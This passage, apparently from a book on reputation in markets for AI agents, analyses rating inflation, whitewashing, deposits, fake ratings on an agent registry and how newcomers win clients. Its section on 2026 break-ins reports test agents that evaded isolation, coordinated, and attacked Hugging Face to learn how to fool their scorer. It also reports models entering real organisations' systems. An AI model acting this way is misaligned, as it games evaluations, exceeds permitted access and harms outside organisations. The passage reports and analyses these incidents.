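To test whether the workers had simply improved, the researchers compared the stars with the written comments beside them. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict a score from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become somewhat warmer, but the stars had risen much more, and they attributed over half of the increase in stars to inflation. Employers who called a worker's output "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

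For a time, the site also asked employers for a private rating that it showed to nobody else. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more.

Filippas and colleagues attribute the trend to employers' discomfort with giving bad ratings. An employer may fear an angry reply or not want to damage a worker's livelihood. If most workers have four stars, a three-star rating does little harm. But as employers inflate their ratings, the average rises and three stars do more harm, so the next employer is more reluctant to give them.

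A change to the website made it possible to test this explanation. After collecting private ratings for ten months, the site began to publish each worker's average, combining ratings in batches so that workers could not tell who had given which score. The private ratings began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Employers probably did not want to hurt the workers, since workers could not easily retaliate against a rater they could not identify. Anonymity alone will not prevent this kind of inflation. The 2022 version of the paper by Filippas and colleagues reports rising averages in five online marketplaces.

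Many dissatisfied eBay buyers leave no feedback. When Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied the site in 2015, the median seller had 100% positive ratings, and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. Nosko and Tadelis proposed counting positive ratings as a share of all sales, including those that buyers did not rate. A seller with 100 sales, 60 positive ratings and one negative rating would score 98% on the usual measure but 60% on theirs.

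They found that buyers were less likely to buy from anyone on eBay again after dealing with a seller who scored badly on this measure. The bad seller therefore bears only part of the lost business, and the other sellers on the site bear the rest. Something similar could happen with agents. If a client loses money through a careless start-up and decides never to buy from a small vendor again, every honest small vendor loses a potential customer to the large ones.

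*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) is more encouraging about eBay. It fits a model of rating behavior to the site's data and finds that ratings can identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy after 25 transactions. High average ratings can still be useful, because a single complaint is very informative when complaints are rare.

But an eBay buyer can quickly see whether a parcel arrived. Suppose a bad invoice agent misdirects one payment in 10,000 and a good one misdirects one in 100,000. If 25 clients each run 300 payments and report every error, the bad agent still has a 47% chance of a perfect record, compared with 93% for the good one. A buyer would learn fairly little from 25 ratings, even without inflation or the fabricated ratings that the next chapter discusses.

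### When customers are stuck or the firm is about to close

A client who learns that the vendor skipped its tests may still decide to stay. Suppose moving to another invoice agent would cost the client $6,000 in staff time and disruption. The client believes the skipped tests add a 5% chance each year of losing $40,000, an expected cost of $2,000 a year. Staying is cheaper if the client plans to use the service for less than three more years. The vendor then keeps its income and learns that it can skip the tests.

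Market power has a similar effect. In Bar-Isaac's model from the previous chapter, a monopolist that loses its customers' trust can still sell to people with no alternative. A dominant AI company could therefore have a smaller share of its profit at risk than a small vendor, even if it earns far more.

Small vendors are more likely to fail the other requirement, having enough future profit to protect. If the established invoice vendor's owners decided to close in six months, they would have only about $56,000 of profit left to lose. At a 50% chance of discovery, the tests are worthwhile only if the owners have at least $60,000 at stake, so they would skip them. With seven months left, they would have about $65,000 at stake and would run the tests. This assumes that clients discover the breach immediately. If discovery takes a year, reputation gives an owner who plans to leave sooner no reason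 to run the tests. Cabral and Hortaçsu's evidence that eBay sellers attract more complaints just before they leave the site fits this pattern. Much of a large company's advantage may come from its customers' expectation that it will exist next year.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws, some of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging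 Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

Two of the investigators worked at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the third worked at Redwood Research, a research organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, August 26. The headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, referred to what the company "still hasn't disclosed."

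Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30, days after OpenAI's first disclosure, PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in environments with no internet connection. A misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the models online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

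In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which dated from January. Its first search had missed the incident, and the company found the relevant transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Anthropic had not known about the intrusion for about seven months. Customers cannot punish a breach that the company itself has not noticed, and here an outside review helped reveal it.

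No public figures show whether either company lost customers, revenue or contracts because of these incidents. Either could have lost business and still grown, because demand for AI was rising quickly and both were releasing new models. Suppose a company's revenue would have grown by 10% a month but grows by 8% a month after a scandal. Six months later, its revenue is up 59% but is about a tenth lower than it would have been.

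Armour and colleagues' method cannot supply the missing number either, because it requires a traded share price and both companies were privately held that summer. It also works best when all the news arrives on one day, but the facts about these break-ins came out over several weeks.

The studies of fines and pollution suggest that the reputational loss may be small, because the harm fell on organisations that were not buying the service. But the comparison is imperfect, because customers who see an agent break into a stranger's computers have some reason to worry about what it might do inside their own, whereas depositors learn little about the safety of their savings when a bank fails to catch money launderers. Even so, Anthropic had switched off its models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, so customers might reasonably expect the product on sale to behave better.

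A developer may be sued over a break-in even if its customers do not react. The lawsuit can cost it a great deal, but that cost is a legal penalty rather than a loss of reputation. While the case is pending, any reputational loss is also harder to measure, because nobody yet knows how much to subtract from the total loss for legal costs.

Anthropic's decision to search for incidents and publish them may show that it cared about its reputation. Once OpenAI had admitted to a break-in, customers were likely to ask whether its rivals had similar problems, and a company that stayed silent risked looking worse if the truth came out later. But Anthropic may also have disclosed the incidents because the organisations whose systems Claude had entered might have gone public themselves, or because it expected few customers to leave over harm to outsiders and so had little to lose by admitting it. Disclosure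 is therefore consistent with both a strong and a weak reputational threat.

### How wide the gap is between large and small vendors

Extending the invoice example to a large vendor shows where size helps. This vendor has 2,000 clients, each as profitable as before, and $50 million in reputational capital. The table gives the share of clients that must leave after discovery for each promise to be worth keeping, again assuming a 50% chance of discovery. The newcomer has only one client, so its figure is the chance that this client leaves.

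| | Newcomer (1 client) | Established vendor (20 clients) | Large vendor (2,000 clients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on forged invoices ($30,000 in total) | Not worthwhile even at 100% | 12% | 0.12% |
| Human check of changed bank details ($1,500 per client) | 12% | 12% | 12% |

As in the previous chapter, size helps with the tests, whose cost is fixed, but not with the human checks. The large vendor would run the tests even if only three clients in 2,000 were likely to leave. But dropping the human checks would save it $3 million. If it lost 2.31% of its reputational capital, the proportion Armour and colleagues measured, its expected loss would be about $580,000, so reputation would not stop it from dropping the checks. The newcomer would keep them as long as its client had at least a 12% chance of leaving.

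The 2.31% comes from share prices, mostly of British financial firms, and may be far from the true figure for AI companies. Small vendors' clients may also be just as reluctant to leave as large vendors' clients. Still, the gap in incentives between large and small vendors looks narrower than a comparison of their future profits suggests. Large vendors' customers are more likely to learn of a failure, and large vendors have much stronger reasons to pay for fixed-cost safeguards, such as testing and security research. But they do not have clearly stronger reasons to keep promises whose cost grows with each client, or to protect people who are not their clients.

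A large company can more reliably pay for the damage it causes than a small one. A judgment-proof start-up, however much it valued its reputation, could not compensate a business whose systems its agent had damaged.

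## Whether an AI agent can carry a reputation

Most of the calculations so far are based on the assumptions that a vendor caught cheating cannot come back under a new name and that its past ratings describe the product it sells today. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, because a vendor can close one account and open another, or replace the software behind a familiar name overnight.

A rating of an agent can attach to any of three things:

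- The vendor is the firm that chose the base model, wrote the checks and answers for the result.
- The product name is the label under which clients find the agent and read its ratings.
- The configuration is the particular combination of base model, instructions, tools and memory that did the work.

When a client rates a human bookkeeper, the rating applies to one person who has the name, does the work and takes the blame. An AI agent's ratings usually accumulate under its product name, but its performance depends on its configuration, which the vendor can change.

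### A thousand good ratings and a new base model

Suppose each of the established invoice vendor's twenty clients rates the agent once a month. After a little over four years, the vendor has 1,000 ratings, all good. If it then switches the agent to a cheaper base model, the name, price and ratings page stay the same.

If the vendor had changed nothing, the ratings would be strong evidence. Assuming the months are independent, an agent that gave clients a bad month more than 0.3% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. But the new configuration has no record. It may read invoices better than the old one, or it may follow a fraudster's hidden instruction that the old one ignored.

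The ratings are still evidence about the vendor, which has chosen a decent model before and written sensible checks. They are much weaker evidence of how well it manages a change of model. If the vendor changed models five times in those four years and its ratings never fell, a buyer has only five successful changes to judge by. A vendor that mishandled 45% of its changes would still have a 5% chance of five successes in a row.

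*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) defines drift as a change in an agent's reliability that its public description does not reflect. Mittal proposes that each description name the software version, cite the test results behind its claims and carry an expiry date. A new version would cancel the earlier evidence and trigger new tests. The proposal is conceptual, and Mittal does not measure how much real agents change when vendors swap models.

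If a marketplace cancelled the whole record after an upgrade, a vendor with four years of ratings would have a reason to keep an old model, even one with a known security flaw, or to upgrade without telling anyone. The marketplace could instead keep one record for the vendor, which continues through every change, and another for the configuration, which restarts each time. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes dividing records by the context of the work and the method used to verify it. A client looking for an invoice agent could then ignore praise for the same agent's emails.

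Either scheme requires someone to notice the change, and sometimes even the vendor does not. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, write that cloud providers routinely update models without notice. They also cite an index of AI agents in which most products relied on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. One developer's update could therefore alter the agents of many competing vendors on the same day, and their ratings would not show it until something went wrong.

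### Cheap identities and the dues newcomers pay

A vendor can also drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Suppose the established invoice vendor, once caught skipping its tests, could reopen under another name and have twenty clients again after six months without income. Being caught would then cost it about $56,000 instead of $500,000. With a 50% chance of discovery, its expected loss would be $28,000, which is less than the $30,000 the tests cost, so it would skip them.

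*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how well a community can protect itself against this. In its model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take a new name for free. Each period, new players replace a fixed share of the population.

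If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return under a new name and nobody can distinguish it from an honest newcomer. Threatening to end all cooperation whenever anyone cheats would also fail in a large population, because somebody cheats almost every period, by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation would collapse.

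Friedman and Resnick found that newcomers must instead "pay their dues." A newcomer cooperates, and established players sometimes take advantage of it. They must do so often enough that cheating once and starting again does not pay. If a tenth of the players leave each period, this means exploiting newcomers in about 58% of such meetings. When a share α of players leaves each period, the average player earns

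1 − α/(2 − α)

points per period, compared with 1 point under full cooperation. For a turnover of a tenth, the average is 0.947, a loss of about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with rare mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better.

The seemingly small loss falls mainly on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. A fresh start would have to cost at least $60,000 to deter the established invoice vendor from skipping its tests. An honest start-up would have to bear the same cost, perhaps by charging low prices as in Shapiro's model. The newcomer with one client has future profits worth only $25,000, so it would not enter the market unless it expected to grow.

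A cash entry fee could replace the dues, and it would waste less because somebody receives the money. But Friedman and Resnick showed that a fee has a similar defect when some entrants are richer than others, because a fee large enough to deter a wealthy cheat can exclude an honest entrant with little money.

### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

Whitewashing is most dangerous when a seller can first build a good name and then exploit it in one large theft. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice and represents a reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, is how good the ratings are, and the maturity, M, is how much evidence supports them. An average of 4.9 stars from three clients has the same level as 4.9 stars from 3,000 clients but much lower maturity.

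F and M together determine v, the volume of business the seller attracts. A better score brings in more business, especially when a long record supports it, and a seller with no score or no record attracts none. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so the largest possible volume is 1.

In each period, an honest seller earns a fee, f, on each unit of business, less the cost of its effort. A seller that cheats collects a single payoff of

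(θ − κS)v − κR

and then continues from a worse position. Here θ is the share of the business it can steal, κS is the share it has posted as a deposit and forfeits, and κR is the fixed cost of starting over. In their baseline, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06, so a theft brings in almost twelve periods' fees at once.

Whether theft pays depends largely on how much the seller values the future. If a dollar in the next period is worth 95 cents today, the right to collect the fee forever is worth 1.20 per unit of business. That is well above the 0.70 the seller could steal, so a better reputation makes the seller more honest. If a dollar in the next period is worth only 90 cents today, the fees are worth 0.60, and each extra unit of business adds more to the gain from theft than to the value of honesty.

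The table applies their formulas to this less patient seller. The assumptions are that the seller has posted no deposit, that starting over costs 0.05 and brings in very little business, and that reputation otherwise changes so slowly that it is effectively constant.

| | Modest reputation (v = 0.25) | Strong reputation (v = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | 0.150 | 0.486 |
| Value of stealing and starting over | 0.130 | 0.522 |
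| More profitable choice | Stay honest | Steal |

The switch comes at a volume of about 0.45. Below it, the fixed cost of starting over outweighs the extra gain from theft.

The invoice vendor faces a similar choice if it can redirect its clients' payments to itself. Suppose each client pays $100,000 of bills a month through the agent, and disappearing and starting again costs a vendor $100,000 on top of its lost reputational capital. The newcomer, which has $25,000 of reputational capital, could steal $100,000 in a month, so it is better off staying honest. The established vendor, which has $500,000, could steal $2 million and come out $1.4 million ahead. The model leaves out the risk of prison, which real vendors also face.

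A larger reputation tempts a vendor to cheat only when the gain from cheating grows with the money clients entrust to the vendor. The saving from skipping tests does not grow with that money.

How a marketplace treats a seller's record after a theft also matters. If the seller keeps its name and a new rating has a weight of 10%, a rating of zero lowers a score of 0.90 only to 0.81, and the seller keeps its long history. Gatta and colleagues found that forcing a cheat to start from nothing generally deters cheating better than letting it continue with a lower score. Even an easily obtained new identity helps a cheat only if the new name is worth more than the damaged one, so a seller that is barely penalized has no need to whitewash its record by changing names.

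A deposit reduces the gain from theft. (A later chapter covers how deposits work and who decides when the vendor forfeits one.) Gatta and colleagues give a threshold for its size as a share of the business:

(θ − f − κR/v_max) / (1 − a),

where v_max is the largest volume the seller could attract and a is what it costs the seller each period to have a dollar locked up. With the baseline figures and a cost of 3 cents, the threshold is 61 cents per dollar of business. Above it, a theft brings in less than one period's honest income, before the cost of effort.

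This threshold is based only on the current period's payoffs. A smaller deposit is enough to keep a seller honest if it also counts its future income. For the less patient seller in the table, their formulas imply that a deposit of about 8 cents per dollar would be enough, even at the largest volume.

The difference matters to honest vendors, whose money is locked up too. The 61-cent deposit would cost them 30% of their fee, compared with 4% for the 8-cent deposit. Gatta and colleagues also show that a larger deposit never increases an honest seller's effort and may reduce it, because it makes business less profitable and a good reputation therefore worth less. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. They chose their figures to illustrate the theory, so neither percentage is a guide to what a real marketplace should require.

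### The argument that agents lack the grounding for reputation

Gatta and colleagues assume that whoever controls the agent cares about future income. Hu and colleagues doubt that rating a language-model agent can discipline anything. Their argument has five steps:

1. Reputation works as a loop. People observe conduct, trust the rated party more or less as a result, and so reward or punish it. The rated party must keep one identity, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly and remember the consequences. Others must be able to see its conduct and learn from its punishment. Punishment must hurt, and a new identity must be expensive.
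2. Human beings meet these conditions because they have bodies, which persist, suffer and cannot be copied.
3. Language-model agents do not meet them. An operator can swap any of an agent's parts. Its character depends on written instructions and can drift during ordinary use. Its model does not learn from experience while in service, and others can erase or edit its stored memories. A copy costs almost nothing.
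4. A good score therefore does not identify, predict or correct the agent behind it, but it may persuade users to trust the agent with more.
5. Governments and developers should constrain and monitor agents while they work instead of rating them afterwards.

There is good evidence for parts of the third step. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic, and another in which attackers planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate. They also describe how an agent could complete thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours to build a record, then exploit it in one valuable job, which means that what Gatta and colleagues call maturity would be easy to manufacture.

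The conclusion is much weaker when buyers reward and punish the vendor. The invoice agent does not need to fear losing clients if its vendor fears losing them. The vendor remembers what went wrong, can afford better tests and loses income when clients leave. A restaurant chain can likewise have a reputation for clean kitchens even though its cooks come and go. Hu and colleagues accept that corporate reputation works because shareholders lose wealth and employees lose jobs. The same reasoning applies to a small vendor, which also has owners and employees.

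They reply that holding the operator accountable works for today's services but will work less well as agents delegate to one another. Suppose the invoice agent hires another firm's agent to check bank details, and that agent hires a third. The invoice agent's vendor may take the blame for an error it could hardly have prevented, which weakens the link between its care and its reputation. But the vendor decided to let its agent hire others, and the prospect of blame gives it a reason to restrict which ones, much as a builder who answers for subcontractors has a reason to choose them carefully.

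Hu and colleagues' argument is strongest for agents with no identifiable owner, such as abandoned software that is still running or an agent that covers its own running costs with money it earns on a blockchain. There may be nobody who cares what happens to such an agent's score. The small vendors considered here are different because the law can hold them responsible.

Attaching the reputation to the vendor instead of the agent does not solve the problem of swapped parts. Fear of losing clients may lead a vendor to test a new base model, but old ratings still cannot show whether the new model works. As one remedy, Hu and colleagues propose binding an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change resets its reputation and triggers a new evaluation. That would make sense only if ratings of an unchanged configuration had some value, so the proposal suggests that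 reputation is more useful for agents than they claim.

### Ratings on an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent without proving who they are, and any account except the agent's registered owner or operator can rate it. This leaves the standard open to Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party runs and presents as independent.

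Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To find Sybil identities, they traced which account first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
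| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. The agents in the second row had only declared a service, so the share that worked may have been even lower.

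A shared source of funds does not prove fraud, since a company that pays to set up its customers' accounts would leave the same trace. But the largest groups also rated long lists of agents in turn, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

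At these prices, 1,000 fabricated ratings would cost $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base. The invoice vendor needed more than four years to earn that many. A cheat may need fewer, because the registry's built-in summary is a simple average and the standard sets no sensible limit on scores. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about minus 155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

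Almost no rating came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made a payment of the kind agents there usually accept.

The standard's designers warned that an unfiltered average is easy to manipulate, and expected other services to filter the ratings. They also planned a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but nobody had deployed it on these blockchains by May. Little money was at stake, as the median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments the researchers could trace to it. The study is good evidence of what happens when identities and ratings are almost free, but it does not show how well a marketplace with paying clients and identity checks would work.

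Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or a completed task, and limiting the influence of each person rather than each account. Requiring payment would not be enough by itself, because a vendor could pay itself through a second account and lose only the transaction fee.

### What verified legal identity would and would not repair

A marketplace could require each vendor to prove which company or person is behind its account. This would make whitewashing harder if the check covers the people who control the company. If it covers only the company, a cheat can register another one and pass the check.

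Checking the reviewers' identities as well would stop one person from posing as a thousand clients, but a vendor could still ask friends for praise or pay real clients for it, and honest clients would still give inflated ratings. A wronged client would know whom to sue, but a vendor with $50,000 in assets would be as judgment-proof as before.

An identity check would not reveal a change of base model either. The vendor's name would still be accurate, but the ratings under it could describe software that no longer runs. A change of owner can also make past ratings misleading. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay attached to it. A small company can also change owners and keep its name. The marketplace would have to record both kinds of change for buyers to know how much of a rating history still applies.

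Vendors might not have to reveal their names to the public. Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted intermediary issue each person only one identifier for each market, using a cryptographic technique that keeps the intermediary from knowing which identifier belongs to whom. In their model, this restores almost complete cooperation, because nobody can return under a new identifier and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. But the players in that model leave at random times they can't foresee, unlike an owner who plans to close. An invoice vendor's clients would also need some way to learn its legal name if they had to sue.

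Honest newcomers would benefit most from identity checks. Buyers would have less reason to suspect that a new vendor is a past cheat using a new name, and could demand smaller dues. Buyers would still have no evidence of how well the newcomer's agent works.

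## How a vendor without a record wins its first customers

Clients want to see a record before they trust a new vendor, but the vendor can only build one by serving clients. Hiring the vendor can be a bad deal for its first client even when the market as a whole would gain.

Suppose twenty firms each need an invoice agent for three years. The established vendor's agent leaves each firm $3,000 a year better off after fees. The newcomer's agent is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, it leaves a client $5,000 a year better off. If it is bad, it leaves the client $15,000 worse off in the first year, and the client then goes back to the established vendor.

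The first firm to try the newcomer can expect to lose $5,000 in the first year, when it could have gained $3,000 from the safe option. If the agent turns out to be good, the firm gains an extra $2,000 in each of the other two years, so its expected extra gain over those years is $2,000. Going first therefore leaves the firm $6,000 worse off on average.

But if that firm publishes an honest review, the other nineteen can wait a year and switch only if the agent is good. The expected later gains for all twenty firms then total $40,000, against a first-year cost of $8,000. Economists call this an information externality, because one client pays to produce information that the others use for free.

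The vendor could offer its first client a discount for taking the risk. A discount of $6,000 would be enough, but that is half the year's fee and all of the vendor's profit on that client.

### Evidence from markets for remote work

Freelancers selling their work online face the same problem. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) argues that employers hire too few inexperienced workers when hiring them reveals information about their ability that benefits the workers, but the workers cannot compensate the employer for producing it. To test this, Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave them public evaluations, some detailed and some coarse.

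Being hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further. Because Pallais chose the workers at random, the gains cannot be due to an employer's skill at spotting talent. The second result suggests that the invoice vendor should ask its first client for a report on how many invoices the agent handled and which errors it made, since later clients would learn much less from a five-star rating alone. The first client may still be harder to find than a freelancer's first employer, because the client has more to lose.

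A newcomer can also borrow someone else's reputation. *Landing the first job* (Stanton and Thomas, 2016) studied small "outsourcing agencies" on oDesk, a marketplace for remote work. A successful freelancer typically founded the agency and brought in inexperienced workers, whose profiles then showed the agency's name and average rating. Employers still hired and supervised each worker directly.

The working paper *Landing The First Job* (Stanton and Thomas, 2014) covers 83,029 new workers outside the United States between August 2008 and December 2009. About 13% belonged to an agency when they first applied for a job. Inexperienced agency members were at least 75% more likely to find any work than similar workers without an agency, and their first hourly wages were 20% higher.

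Stanton and Thomas tested whether agencies had simply recruited people whom employers would have liked anyway. They looked at workers who joined an agency after they had started applying for jobs. These workers asked for higher wages as soon as the agency's name appeared on their profiles, yet employers became more likely to hire them. The advantage of agency membership shrank once workers had records of their own. Good feedback raised independent workers' wages by 10% and agency members' wages by 3%.

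An agency's word was credible because its founder had something to lose. Founders collected roughly 5% or 6% of members' wages, and every member's ratings counted permanently toward the agency's public score. After bad feedback, an agency was significantly more likely to stop taking on new members. Founders could also judge recruits easily because they often knew them offline. Relying on such ties limits how many newcomers this arrangement can help, and the average agency had only about three workers employed during the study.

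A software consultancy could vouch for a former colleague's invoice agent in much the same way. A dishonest vendor would struggle to get this kind of backing, because it would have to fool someone who knows the business and whose income is at risk. The vendor could set up a sham agency to praise itself, but that agency would have no record either. Vouching does not pay a client who loses money, unlike the guarantees that a later chapter covers.

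### What a newcomer can do alone

A vendor with no contacts can still make an offer that a worse vendor would be reluctant to match. The offer helps clients choose only if it would cost a bad vendor more than a good one.

#### Low opening prices

Low prices often fail this test. Suppose a careful vendor spends $500 a month to serve a client and a careless one spends $200. The $6,000 discount lowers the first-year fee to $500 a month. The careful vendor breaks even, while the careless one makes $3,600 before its client leaves.

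At $200 a month, the careless vendor makes nothing in that year. The careful one loses $3,600, and recovers it within eight months of returning to its normal price. This loss is the entry cost in Shapiro's model. But even a price of zero would not deter a thief who wants access to $100,000 of a client's payments each month.

#### Free trials

A free trial on a few hundred live invoices reveals little about rare errors. The client would learn more by adding 50 forgeries to a batch of old invoices and running the agent on them without access to real money, so that no money is at risk if it fails. An agent that misses 1% of forgeries has a 61% chance of catching all 50, compared with about 0.5% for one that misses 10%. A dishonest vendor could still have staff check the trial invoices by hand, or use an expensive base model for the trial and a cheaper one afterwards. A good trial therefore helps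 a client reject incompetent vendors, but it does not stop a competent one from lowering its quality later.

#### Payment by result

Payment by result is almost worthless as a signal if the invoice vendor charges only for correct payments. A client with 300 invoices a month pays about $3.33 for each, so a vendor whose agent misdirects one payment in 10,000 gives up about $3.33 in fees for every 10,000 invoices.

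A promise to refund the whole year's fee after any misdirected payment is more informative. Over 3,600 invoices, an unreliable agent that misdirects one in 10,000 has a 30% chance of misdirecting at least one, while a reliable agent that misdirects one in 100,000 has a 3.5% chance. The promise therefore costs the unreliable agent's vendor about $3,600 a year on average, and the reliable agent's vendor about $420. But a careless vendor with costs of $200 a month would still earn about $6,000 a year from the client at the normal price, so it could afford to make the same promise.

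To remove that profit, the vendor would have to promise to pay about $32,000 for an error. This would cost the vendor of the reliable agent only about $1,100 a year on average. But a vendor with no money can promise $32,000 as easily as $12,000, so the client needs assurance that the vendor can pay. They would also have to agree on what counts as an error, since the client would gain from blaming its own mistakes on the agent.

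#### Rewards for honest reviews

A vendor can also pay clients for reviews, good or bad. In March 2012, the Chinese marketplace Taobao began letting sellers offer a small rebate for informative feedback. A program judged whether each comment was detailed enough, favourable or not. Taobao froze the money for the rebates in advance, so sellers could not refuse to reward a critic.

*Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2016) analyzed almost seven million transactions by 12,857 sellers of mobile phones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans. Each seller's sales of the same item were nearly 30% higher, on average, in months with a rebate than in months without one. The published version (2020) reports a 36% increase.

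The average cash rebate was 1.4 yuan, on items with an average price of 173 yuan, so the discount alone probably did not attract buyers. The number of ratings with no written comment also rose by about 14%, although those ratings could not earn a rebate. Li and colleagues concluded that buyers took the offer as a sign of quality. Sellers were more likely to offer rebates when their rating grade was low and when a larger share of their current ratings was positive. But the sellers chose when to offer rebates, and may have improved their listings at the same time.

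Offering rebates for honest reviews is meant to deter bad sellers, who would be paying for bad publicity. But Lingfang Li's *Reputation, Trust, and Rebates* (2010) found an outcome in a theoretical model in which good and bad sellers both offer rebates, and only the feedback reveals which is which. Buyers of jeans can give that feedback within days, but a client of the unreliable invoice agent would probably have nothing bad to report after a month. The agent's vendor could therefore buy honest reviews almost as safely as a better vendor could. The vendor could also pay the rebates to fake clients it controls.

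Who pays the reward can also affect ratings. On Taobao, rebates did not make ratings more favourable for the same item. Li and colleagues contrast this with an eBay experiment in which nobody enforced the seller's promise to pay. Feedback became more favourable in that experiment, perhaps because buyers feared that criticism would cost them the rebate.

### When the buyer is an AI agent

A client may ask its own AI agent to choose a vendor. This could help a newcomer, because the agent could cheaply test every candidate on the same forged invoices, and no client would have to be the first to risk real money. Most experiments so far have instead studied how models choose among listings, usually for consumer goods.

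Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time, such as staplers or toothpaste. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, and asked three models to pick one. The table shows what happens to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
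|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models were also more likely to choose products with more reviews. If their estimated sensitivities to price and reviews held far beyond the range that Allouah and colleagues tested, a seller with 10 reviews would have to charge 65% to 88% less than a seller with 1,000 to be equally attractive, depending on the model. Against a rival charging $1,000 a month, the new invoice vendor could then charge at most $350, which is below its cost of $500. The "Overall Pick" label could offset some of this disadvantage, but only if the shop gives it to sellers with short records. The chapter on certification takes up that question.

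Brand names can hurt newcomers as well. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) presented GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash with one real skincare brand and nine invented ones, all with identical prices, ratings and reviews. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But in head-to-head comparisons, they chose an invented brand half the time when it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. At the smallest rating advantage tested, Claude switched to the invented brand in only 22% of trials, compared with 92% for GPT-4o-mini and 83% for Gemini.

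The invented brands started with as many reviews as the famous one, whereas a real newcomer would have fewer. The experiment therefore suggests that a competitor's famous name is a fairly weak barrier by itself, and that a newcomer's short record may matter more.

Chu and Hou also found that dishonest sellers could gain an advantage at no cost. When one invented brand added claims such as a fabricated clinical trial, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands did so, the real brand's share recovered to 94%. Invented brands that made no such claims received no recommendations once others were making them. An honest newcomer could therefore lose to a dishonest one before it competes with the established brand.

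Stronger models may be harder to fool with fake credentials and reviews. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants and building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for orders. Fake credentials and reviews had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they drew more payments from smaller models such as GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

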